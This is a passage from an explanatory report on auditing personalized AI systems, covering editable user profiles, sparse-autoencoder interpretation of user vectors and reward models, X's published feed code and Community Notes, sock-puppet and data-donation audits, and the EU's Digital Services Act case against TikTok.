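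A system can be designed to ignore the readable text in some cases. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built a recommender that writes an editable profile from the images, audio or video of items a person has chosen. During part of its training, one component receives the written profile half the time and a vector from the person's history the other half, so it learns to work with either. They describe using the vector for people with a known history, because it is more accurate, and the text for newcomers or people who have edited their profile. Ana could then read an accurate profile that did not affect her recommendations until she edited it.

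An edit test would not reveal this, because editing the profile would make the system switch to using the text. The auditor would have to leave the profile unedited and compare results with and without the history.

The model may also receive a different text from the one Ana sees. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model rewrites a general profile for each type of task before another model uses it. The rewritten profiles had 22.8% as many tokens as the originals and raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, so operators have good reason to adopt the method. In a check on one dataset, the original profile supported 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten versions, but these kept only 83.3% of the evidence that mattered for the task. The model that wrote the answer never received the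 rest, so if Ana edited one of the missing details, the answer would not change. The auditor should ask for both the profile on Ana's screen and the exact text that the final model received.

In a large recommender, an edit has to pass through several stages. One component usually picks candidates from the whole catalogue before another ranks them. If Ana's new interest in sailing reaches only the ranking stage, and the candidates include no sailing videos, her edit can't bring her any. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that carries edits through the choice of candidates, the ranking and the final delivery, and measures which components use them. Those measurements would show an auditor where an edit stops having an effect.

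With a chat assistant, the auditor can also look for claims about the user that the text doesn't support. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes one way to do this. A model receives a few facts about a user and tasks that invite it to go beyond them, such as describing the user's home or saying what stresses them most. A second model lists every claim about the user in the answers and compares each one with those facts.

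An unsupported claim may be a guess or may come from a hidden record, and checking whether it is true can help tell which. If the assistant correctly names the street where Ana grew up, and her profile doesn't mention it, a guess is very unlikely. If it wrongly says she has a cat, it probably guessed. The two problems need different remedies, since deleting a hidden record would not stop a model from guessing.

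### What a written standard adds

Researchers could identify these failures because the text described preferences they could check against the system's output. If a user asks for fewer mystery films, anyone can write down the expected result in advance, and the user can understand that the system has failed when more appear. The failures can still make readable text look no better than a vector, or even worse, since a clear profile that the system ignores gives false reassurance.

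An unlabelled vector provides no such standard. Predictions made from it can be wrong, but no outcome would show that Ana's value of −1.5 is false, so an auditor can't find a discrepancy between what Ana reads in her record and what the system does.

The evidence supports part of this reply. Zhou and colleagues made plain-language predictions from a profile and found cases where the predictions failed, as did Mamie and van den Bergh. Neither group tested a vector this way. The claim that a vector lacks a standard rests instead on mathematics, since training can produce different numbers that give identical predictions.

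The gap is also hard for a user to see. The researchers could edit profiles freely, repeat runs and control which films the system ranked. Ana would see only one list of recommendations at a time, so she would not notice a change in 67 of 2,500 pairings. She can state in text what the system should do, but she may need an auditor with access to the system to find out whether it does.

Finding a gap also doesn't show what caused it. Zhou and colleagues traced much of their gap to missing information about films, and Mamie and van den Bergh traced theirs to training on ratings instead of rankings. Rewriting the profile would not have solved the problem in either case.

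The reply is weakest when the text is vague. A single joke violates "no jokes", but if Ana's profile lists a preference for a balance of detail and brevity, almost any answer fits it. An auditor could run all four tests on that profile and still have no stated standard for judging the results.

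## Can a learned vector be made readable afterwards?

If someone could translate Ana's −1.5 into words after training, an auditor could test the description as they would a written profile. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features, which a language model can then try to name. Some researchers instead change how they train the reward model so that its parts are easier to name.

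### How a sparse autoencoder works

A user vector of 128 numbers may have to represent several hundred tastes, so each number plays a part in many of them. If most people have only a few of those tastes, a network can learn to separate them. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, do this in four steps:

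1. **Encode.** The network computes w = ReLU(W_enc u + b), where u is the user vector, W_enc and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list w has one entry per feature and is longer than u.
2. **Keep few features active.** A penalty of λ times the sum of w pushes most entries to zero. A common variant, TopK, simply keeps the k largest.
3. **Reconstruct.** The network computes û = W_dec w. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with length 1, so û is a weighted sum of the active features' directions.
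4. **Name.** For each feature, a language model reads the histories of ten users who activate it strongly and ten who don't activate it at all. It returns a name, a one-sentence description and a confidence score.

Steps 1 to 3 are trained together to minimize

‖û − u‖² + λ Σ w_j

The network could rebuild Ana's vector (0.8, −1.5) as 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, −1), at a penalty of 2.3λ, or as 1.7 × (0.47, −0.88), at a penalty of 1.7λ. The single feature has the smaller penalty for Ana, but all users share the same directions, so training favours directions that rebuild many people's vectors with few active features. Rotating the whole file would also rotate these directions and leave everyone's best code unchanged. This removes one ambiguity of the raw vector. Stretching the file can still change the code, because it changes the size of the errors.

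### Known habits and real shoppers

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the method recovers users' actual tastes by creating synthetic users whose tastes were known. They defined 75 shopping habits and gave each of 100,000 users between two and six of them, in proportions such as 70% "dog lover" and 30% "new parent". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote matching purchase histories, in which 5% to 20% of the orders were unrelated to the assigned habits. The researchers turned these histories into user vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder with 300 features on the vectors alone.

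In the more realistic version, the vectors came from a trained recommender. The sparse autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 habits (97%), while two older methods recovered 59% and 52%. A habit counted as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. That is a loose match, but far closer than chance, since two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

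The amounts were less accurate. The average similarity between a user's recovered mix of habits and the true mix was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. A linear method fitted to the true mixes reached 0.78. One habit was also often split across several features. The median correlation between a feature and its best-matching habit was only 0.28, and it rose to 0.54 when the researchers merged features with similar directions. If Ana's "dog lover" feature is at zero, she may still be a dog lover, because another feature may encode that.

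In this test, the researchers already knew the habits, so they skipped the naming step. The test shows that the method can find the right directions, but not that a language model will name them correctly.

The feature names were tested on two real datasets, one of purchases by 5,027 US consumers and one of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. A language model read the names and picked the features relevant to a query such as "new parents", and the system ranked users by how strongly they activated those features. The shoppers it ranked highest were 5.3 times as likely as average to have reported the relevant life event, either having a child or moving home. For a search based on text summaries of their purchases, the figure was 2.1 times. The names evidently carry information, but each search can combine up to 50 features, so a few wrong names might have little effect on the results.

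The same search is also a privacy risk because, as the researchers point out, anyone with the vectors and the example histories could use it to infer sensitive facts about people. But an operator can find a sensitive feature by its name and remove it, which is much harder with a dense vector.

The searches used only names with a confidence score of at least 0.6. This threshold excluded about a third of the features on the film data but only 7% of the active ones on the purchase data. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the naming model on the purchase data, the names were similar, but Llama gave nearly all of them a confidence of about 0.92, so every name passed. The score therefore depends partly on which model does the naming, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as the probability that a name is right.

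A feature can also be named after a taste when it only tracks how much people watch, as some film features did. To find these features, the researchers compared the users who scored highest on each one with other people who had watched a similar number of films. If no genre or era was more common among the high scorers, the researchers relabelled the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis".

The readable record can be long. About 80 of the 1,024 film features were active for a typical user, so a full record would have about 80 lines.

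### Features that steer a recommender

In the Amazon study, the names describe the vector, but a recommender would still use the vector itself. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the sparse autoencoder inside the recommender. The recommender compresses a person's history into a vector, then expands that vector into a score for every film. The autoencoder sits between these two stages, so the scores come from the sparse code.

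This makes completeness easier to check. In ELSA, one of the two recommenders the researchers tested, everything the system uses about a person passes through the listed features, except for a term that subtracts the films already in the person's history. With 32 active features, ELSA kept 94% to 97% of its ranking quality, depending on how they trained the autoencoder.

They labelled the features with tags that users had given to films, such as "love story", by checking which features each film activated. To steer the recommendations towards feature j, they changed the person's code z to

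(1 − α) z + α e_j

where z is scaled to sum to 1, e_j is 1 for feature j and 0 for all others, and α sets the strength. If Ana's code is 0.6 film noir and 0.4 musicals, steering towards love stories with α = 0.15 gives 0.51 film noir, 0.34 musicals and 0.15 love stories. For one user with a taste for classic Hollywood films, this change added *Titanic*, *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*.

Mild steering generally worked on ELSA. On the other recommender, MultVAE, steering with the feature that best represented each tag failed completely, because many tags shared the same feature. Using the feature most specific to each tag helped only partly. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the steering test for each recommender, even if the labels look equally sensible.

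Some labels were also misleading on ELSA. One feature was the best match for "ralph fiennes", "anthony hopkins", "edward norton", "fbi" and "hannibal lecter". It evidently responds to films about Hannibal Lecter, a fictional serial killer. If the control panel labelled it "ralph fiennes", a user who wanted Fiennes's films, such as *The English Patient*, would get *The Silence of the Lambs*, in which he does not appear.

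Park also personalizes through a sparse code. In MoF, the router that weights the shared scoring heads receives a sparse encoding of the user's history, without the current query. An operator could log this code, but it would be a list of numbers until someone named its features.

### Named features in preference data

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on the language models behind reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to name a reward model's features and sorted them by whether they rose or fell with human preference. One feature that rose with preference concerned privacy, respect and responsible communication.

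*SparseRM* (2025) took its feature names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. On a dataset for distinguishing true answers from false ones, the ten most prominent features included "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". If Ana's file listed a negative weight on the joking feature, a reader would probably conclude that she dislikes humour, but the model may be using the feature to detect falsehoods.

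Preference data may also contain less about values than an auditor expects. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and rejected responses to about 61,000 prompts. GPT-5 mini described and sorted the 50 features most associated with chosen responses and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. In the chosen group, 28 features concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, as did 34 in the rejected group and 15 in a random sample of 50. Only 7 features in the chosen group and 5 in the rejected group concerned subject matter, compared with 18 in the random sample. People did not systematically check the descriptions, which the researchers call approximate.

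### Reward models with experts that can be named

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, point out that these autoencoders learn their features separately from the reward, so the features may have little to do with preferences. They instead train the reward model and its nameable parts together. Their *mixture-of-experts* reward model contains several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts:

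r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

Here r_k is expert k's score for response y to prompt x, and π_k(x) is the expert's weight, with all weights summing to 1. This sum resembles Ana's weighted sum of reward features, except that the weights change with the prompt. To personalize the model, the system keeps the experts fixed and adjusts the router.

With ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts gave similar scores. Wang and colleagues therefore added three terms to the training loss, known as regularizers:

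- **Local sparsity**, the average of H(π(x)) / log K, is low when each prompt goes mainly to one expert.
- **Global balance**, −H(π̄) / log K, is low when the experts get equal shares overall.
- **Expert diversity**, the average of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)² over all pairs of experts, is low when the experts judge responses differently.

K is the number of experts, and H is entropy, which is 0 when one expert has all the weight and log K when all experts have equal weight. π̄ is the average of the weights over a batch of prompts, and Δ_i is the gap between expert i's scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

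With two experts, the router can give one of them most of the weight on each prompt and still use both equally overall. For example, a prompt with weights of 0.97 and 0.03 has a local sparsity term of 0.19, compared with 1 for an even split. If half the prompts have these weights and half have the reverse, the average weights are even and the global balance term is at its minimum of −1.

### Coherence, correspondence and composability

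Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the experts. One was for *coherence*, which means that the prompts sent to an expert have something in common. To test this, they trained five experts on Reddit questions without showing them the topics, then labelled each expert with whichever of four topics was most common among its top prompts. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to its labelled topic.

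*Correspondence* means that the expert behaves differently on those prompts. The researchers compared each expert's accuracy on its own topic with the average accuracy of all the experts. They also directly changed the router's weights on a dataset where the preferred response depends on which quality the user asks for, such as creativity or clarity.

*Composability* means the system can recombine the experts to fit new preferences. The researchers trained a model on general preference data, then adjusted its router using 50 examples of each of seven qualities, including humour and scientific rigour.

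| Test | Measure | Ordinary experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Correspondence | Expert's lead over the average on its own topic | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Composability | Gain in accuracy from 50 examples | 9.6 points | 25.8 points |

In exchange, overall accuracy on the Reddit questions fell by 2 to 3 points, from about 73% to 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the router, which often failed to pick the best expert for academic and professional questions. On the general preference data, accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

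About 41% of the test questions were academic, so an expert that received questions at random would be labelled "academic" and have a purity of about 41%, which is the baseline for the purity figure. High purity can also be misleading. When the researchers varied the strength of the three terms, the highest purity, 92%, came from a model that gave nearly all its weight to a single expert.

Personalization raised accuracy from 46% to 72%, but this was for qualities of a response, not for individual people. On five simulated users, the sparse model gained 2.5 points while the ordinary one lost 0.7. The sparse model's advantage also depends on the training data. When the models were trained on votes from LMArena, a site for comparing chat models, the sparse model gained more, but the two finished almost level, at 79.2% and 78.7%.

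The experts' names are less convincing than the experts themselves. For a model with 20 experts, a language model described each expert from its 20 top prompts. The researchers then used a test from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). A second language model judged whether each of 200 other prompts fitted the description, and the researchers correlated its answers with the router's weights. The average correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.29 for ordinary experts and 0.21 for the sparse autoencoder features that *What's in My Human Feedback?* uses to describe preference data. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the weights.

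One expert was described as handling software engineering and IT advice, but it scored −0.19, so prompts that fitted its description tended to get less weight. Three other experts had nearly identical descriptions, all about harmful or illegal requests. Five human raters found the sparse experts' prompts significantly more coherent than those of ordinary experts, but the improvement in the descriptions was not statistically significant.

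### Random features can score almost as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder has to learn meaningful features to score well. They used language models' internal activations, not user vectors. They fixed some parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let the feature directions move only about 37 degrees from a random start, and compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders.

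| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A plausible name, or even a successful edit, is therefore weak evidence that training has found a feature the model really uses.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, the most common ones, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If the same happens with user vectors, the readable record will be worst for people with unusual tastes.

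Kozaczuk and colleagues replied by running the version with restricted directions on their synthetic shoppers. It performed as well as full training only when the user vectors were very short compared with the number of features. Their real datasets had only four features per number in the vector, so they omitted the comparison for those. The reply is reasonable for the synthetic shoppers, but those had only 75 habits to find. Nobody knows how many tastes a real user file contains, so an auditor would want the comparison on the real data too.

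### What the names leave out

A naming model can only use the words and facts in its examples. For the purchase data, the examples showed product categories, so the model could not name a feature that tracked the time of day people shop. Kozaczuk and colleagues say that features outside the available vocabulary tend to get low confidence scores. They expect richer examples to make these features nameable but have not tested this.

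The naming model can also add details that the vector doesn't contain. The researchers told it not to mention brands or prices, because the purchase vectors held only categories and rough frequencies. Yet one sample name is "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", and unless "premium" came from a category name, it looks like a guess about price. A film feature was named "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster", where "low-quality" is a judgment added by the naming model.

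The features also left some of the variance in the vectors unexplained, 7.5% on the purchase data and 3% to 4% on the film data. That remainder could include something important about a few people. Suppose the total variance is 1, and a rare illness shifts the vectors of one user in 100 by a distance of 1. The shift adds only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1% of the variance. It could be entirely absent from the named features even though the recommender still used it for the people affected.

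### Names that describe without controlling

A feature's name may correctly describe when the feature is active but not what it does. The router of Wang and colleagues takes only the prompt as input, so its experts' names describe requests, not responses. If one expert handles "illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities", an auditor still can't tell whether it favours refusing or helping. The researchers acknowledge this but say names for tasks and topics are still useful because people want different things in different contexts.

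Their tests of control support part of the reply. Giving all the weight to the expert most associated with a quality corrected more than 60% of the choices the model had got wrong without that expert. But randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so only some of the effect came from picking the right expert.

The names were also a poor guide to what the model had learned about a new preference. When the router adapted to "innovativeness", it increased the weight most for the expert on questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise. Wang and colleagues consider such links plausible, but few people who saw that name in their file would guess that it meant they liked innovative answers.

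Wedgwood and colleagues make a more limited claim for their method, which steers a chat model by suppressing features associated with rejected responses. The system can log exactly which features it changed at each word. They warn that the features' descriptions may still be unreliable and may not fully explain the text.

### What an auditor would need

Suppose an operator names Ana's single feature "prefers serious answers" and shows it to her with a strength of 1.7. Before relying on that name, an auditor would need to test it on people whose histories the naming model wasn't given. Someone who can't see the activations should judge from each history whether the name fits, and the auditor can compare these judgements with the feature's strength. The sample should include people with weak activations, since the naming model was given only the strongest examples, and equally active users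 who don't have the feature.

The auditor would then predict the effect of changing the feature and test that prediction, as in an edit test on a written profile. Turning the feature down should make the system less averse to jokes without changing how it treats long answers or missing sources. Changing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to this one. The auditor should also repeat the naming and the edits with a partly random autoencoder. If that autoencoder does just as well, the name is little evidence of what was learned in training.

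A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, should produce a similar feature that is active for the same people. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which features depended heavily on the starting point and the training settings. If the second autoencoder has no feature similar to "prefers serious answers", the operator shouldn't present it as a fact about Ana.

Finally, the auditor needs to know what the names leave out. The auditor could run the recommender on the reconstructed vector instead of the original. If a user's recommendations change, they depend on the part of the vector that the names don't cover.

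All this takes much more access than reading the list of names. The auditor needs the user vectors, the autoencoder, the system that uses the vectors, and many people's histories. Naming the 512 features in the purchase data alone, with 20 examples for each, required up to 10,240 excerpts from people's shopping records. Ana has only her own history, so she can say that a name doesn't describe her, but she can't tell whether the feature is misnamed or the system represents her inaccurately.

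## What have outsiders been able to check in deployed recommender systems?

Researchers ran most of the tests described above on systems they controlled. Outsiders studying a live feed have to work with what the operator publishes, what they can observe from accounts, and what they can legally demand. X has published code for its feed and both code and data for Community Notes, its fact-checking programme. The European Commission has investigated TikTok's feed. All three systems rely on numbers learned from behaviour, so the differences in what outsiders could check mostly reflect their access.

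### X's feed code

X first published part of its recommender code in 2023, updated it in 2025 and released a rewritten system in January 2026. In the new system, a neural network based on X's Grok language model reads a person's past activity and predicts how likely they are to like, reply to or share each post. The final score, according to the documentation from X, is a weighted combination of these predictions:

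score = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of action k, and w_k is the weight X gives that action.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that Ana will like post A and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 3%. If both actions count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites X's 2023 documentation, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With those weights, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so B ranks higher.

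X omitted the weights from the January release, citing "security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He and other researchers identified three main gaps.

| Missing in January 2026 | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|
| Weights on each action | Which behaviour the feed rewards, and which of two posts ranks higher |
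| The trained model | How a person's history changes their predictions, since nobody could run the ranker |
| Training data | Whether bias in the data had carried over into the predictions |

X has since filled some of these gaps. According to Coinlive, a May update included a ranking pipeline that outsiders could run from start to finish. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working weights and the code that filters posts in August. Copying a link to a post, for example, counts 40 times as much as liking it. So the complaint that X hides its weights, which was accurate in January, is now out of date.

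These weights are easier to interpret than Ana's −1.5 because each one belongs to a named action. An auditor with activity logs could also check the predictions that the weights multiply. For example, about 5% of posts with a predicted 5% chance of a reply should get one. But the weights are the same for everyone and only the predictions are personalized, so Ana could know how much a copied link counts without knowing why the model predicts that she will copy one.

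Outsiders also can't confirm from the published code alone that X is running it. In July, Elon Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Following the code to its dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision back to the code, model or data behind it. They recorded a dead end whenever a running component depended on something X had not released, and found 13, including the ranking models, the production values of 30 ranking weights, and the instructions Grok used to label posts.

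One of their examples is a reply written by a paying subscriber and scored for someone who doesn't follow that person. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56% of the original score. But X can override both factors in production, and the original score comes from a model that isn't in the release, so an auditor can read the exact adjustment in the code but can't check the score it is applied to.

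The treatment of paid accounts shows that outsiders can check less when a rule moves into a learned model. In 2023, anyone could read in the code that the scores of subscribers with a blue checkmark were multiplied by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. By 2025, the explicit boost no longer ran, but the ranking model received the author's checkmark status as an input, which might raise a post, lower it or do almost nothing. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. This would measure the effect without anyone interpreting the model's internal numbers, but the auditor has to be able to run the model.

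The code also contained a feature that labelled posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label was used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. However, the system could log how many posts of each kind a person had been shown, and services outside the release could read those logs. The audit therefore could not rule out that X used the label for other purposes.

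Old code can also mislead auditors. The release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed never called, and these parts referred to 36 settings missing from the release. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether the code still ran, they would have counted those settings as points where the audit could go no further. Their findings describe a system that X replaced in January 2026.

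In August, X began testing a tool that shows individual users the labels limiting the reach of their account or posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) notes that the tool mostly provides aggregate statistics in raw data files. The tool covers what happens to the posts people write, not how the system represents what they want to read.

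### How Community Notes works

In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes adding context to posts that may mislead people. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply show the notes with the highest average rating, because a large group with similar views could then promote its own notes. It uses matrix factorization, with one latent number for each person and each note:

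r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r is the predicted rating that contributor u gives note n. The other terms are:

- μ, the general tendency to rate notes as helpful
- i_u, how lenient this contributor is compared with others
- i_n, how helpful the note seems after allowing for viewpoints
- f_u and f_n, the positions of the contributor and the note on a learned scale

The product f_u · f_n raises the prediction when the contributor and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. In the version researchers have studied most closely, X shows a note publicly if i_n is at least 0.4.

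Suppose 100 people rate a note, and μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for each of them. Based on their ratings of other notes, 90 have f_u = 1 and 10 have f_u = −1. The 90 rate the note 1 and the 10 rate it 0. The model fits these ratings exactly with i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Because i_n is only 0.2, the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters approved it. If both groups rate a note 1, viewpoint makes no difference to the ratings, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.7, and X shows the note.

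These numbers are ambiguous in the same way as Ana's vector. Moving every contributor down the scale by 0.5 puts the two groups at 0.5 and −1.5. If the first note's i_n then rises to 0.45, every predicted rating stays the same, but the note now passes the threshold. X's code penalizes large values during training, and this determines which of these versions results. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times the penalty on f_u and f_n, which favors explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. An outsider with the ratings but not the penalties could predict everyone's ratings and still get the wrong list of public notes.

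### Rebuilding the unpublished numbers

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, but its public dataset does not include the learned numbers, which change as ratings arrive. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore recomputed them. For each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they ran X's code on all the ratings up to that point, which gave them a weekly history of the learned numbers for each contributor and note.

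They wanted to know whether a rule introduced in September 2022 had changed how people rated notes. Under the rule, contributors earned the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched each note's eventual status. This could give people with minority views a reason to rate notes as they expected the majority to.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors on the minority side of the scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
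| Average distance of minority contributors from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, 1,202 established contributors | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Notes rated helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Notes rated helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The shift fits Alimohammadi and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, which explains why both helpfulness rates rose, though not why they rose by different amounts. New contributors might also have changed the scale. To check this, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who rated notes before the rule with those who joined afterwards, and found a larger shift among the established contributors. But the model's error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%, so the weekly positions became a less reliable measure of people's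 views while those views seemed to be changing.

The data and code also let the researchers test a different rule, which gave more weight to contributors whose ratings the model could predict consistently, whether or not those contributors agreed with the majority. On later data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. With only the published notes, the researchers could have criticized X's rule but not tested a replacement.

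Chuai and colleagues used the same openness to study what happens after X shows a note. Of 437,396 notes, X displayed 43,782, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, contributors whose past ratings resembled its author's tended to rate it positively, while those with opposing records tended to rate it negatively. Organized groups could try to exploit this, but the pattern can also arise without coordination.

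Researchers usually interpret the learned scale as political ideology, although the equation does not define it that way. The audit does not require this interpretation because it depends on i_n, which has a published threshold and a visible effect. An outsider can recompute i_n and compare the result with the notes X shows, which also tests whether the published code matches the live system.

A personalized feed would be harder to open to outside checks in this way. Community Notes has one latent number per contributor, and the ratings behind it are public contributions to a shared project. The data behind a feed would include what each person watched, skipped and lingered over. Publishing it would let anyone rerun the ranker, but it would seriously compromise users' privacy.

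### Fake accounts and donated histories

Outsiders usually have neither the code nor the data, so most researchers work from the systems' outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code.

In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers use fake accounts that they control. An audit of whether a video feed amplifies weight-loss content could work like this:

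1. The auditor creates 40 accounts with the same stated age, country and settings, and randomly assigns 20 to each group.
2. A script watches every video for the same length of time in the comparison group. In the other group, it watches weight-loss videos to the end and skips the rest.
3. The auditor records every video the feed offers for a week. People label the topics without knowing which account saw which video.
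4. The auditor compares the share of weight-loss videos in the two groups.

If the shares were 30% and 5%, the difference in viewing would be the likely cause. The auditor could then have half the accounts in the first group tap "not interested" on every weight-loss video and see whether their share falls. This resembles the edit test for written profiles, except that the auditor changes the latent record through behaviour and never sees it.

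The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos. If each of the 20 accounts in a group sees 500 videos, the auditor has 10,000 observations per group but only 20 independent results, because a few early recommendations can influence everything an account sees later.

Sock puppets show how the system responds to scripted behaviour, which may not resemble real use. Their histories are short, and a platform that recognizes them could treat them differently. They also have no tastes, so they can't show that a feed has changed what anyone wants.

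In *data donation*, volunteers give researchers records of their own use of a platform. They request a copy of their data from the platform, under data-protection law where it gives them that right, or install software that records their feed. They remove private material before sending the records, and the researchers label the content and may combine it with survey answers. The records can cover years of use, including by people whose lives and interests no script would reproduce.

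The drawback of donated data is that researchers don't control the conditions that produced it. If a donor's feed is full of weight-loss videos, the system may have promoted them or the donor may have searched for them. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and an export may list the videos someone watched but omit the ones they were shown and skipped. Researchers can combine the two methods by having sock puppets replay a donated history and then changing one of the puppets' behaviours. The experiment then starts from a realistic record, and the auditor still controls the comparison.

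### The Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators can combine outside tests with internal evidence. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached EU law, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission objects to a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of video leads to more and more of the same. It considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

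According to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, the Commission examined about 20,000 videos and got records and data from inside the company. Specialists in psychology, psychiatry and system design helped with the analysis. Officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They were concerned about repetition, which an auditor can find only by examining a sequence of recommendations. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

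The Commission also found that TikTok's controls didn't work well enough. Tapping "not interested" may not change the feed because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). If so, TikTok's system has the same fault as the recommenders that barely responded to edited profiles.

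TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to user safety, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

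Other researchers can't settle this dispute by repeating the tests, because the Commission keeps its methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission alleges TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or take effective measures against it. This legal claim is narrower than a claim that the feed made particular people ill.

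Internal experiments could provide stronger evidence of effects. Martin mentions a TikTok review showing that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, which did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing those users with the rest could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they affected wellbeing. A sock-puppet audit could measure only the reduction in repetition, and an outsider might not know that the control group existed.

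### What EU law requires

The Commission's case is based on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of its articles affect what an auditor of a learned recommender can do.

| Article | What the company must do | How it could help an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, along with any options to change them | Provides a written claim to test |
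| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to health, minors, elections and other public interests | Lets a regulator challenge the system's effects without interpreting the model |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Brings in auditors with inside access |
| 38 | Offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling | Provides a feed to compare with the personalized one |
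| 40 | Explain its systems to regulators on request and give approved researchers data for studying these risks | May provide logs, experiments or code |

The comparison under Article 38 isolates the effect of personal data less well than setting a user's personal weights to zero. If the option without profiling orders posts by date, for example, switching to it removes both the personal data and the ranker. Article 37 gives auditors access but doesn't guarantee a good test. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that risk audits without concrete methods could become "audit-washing".

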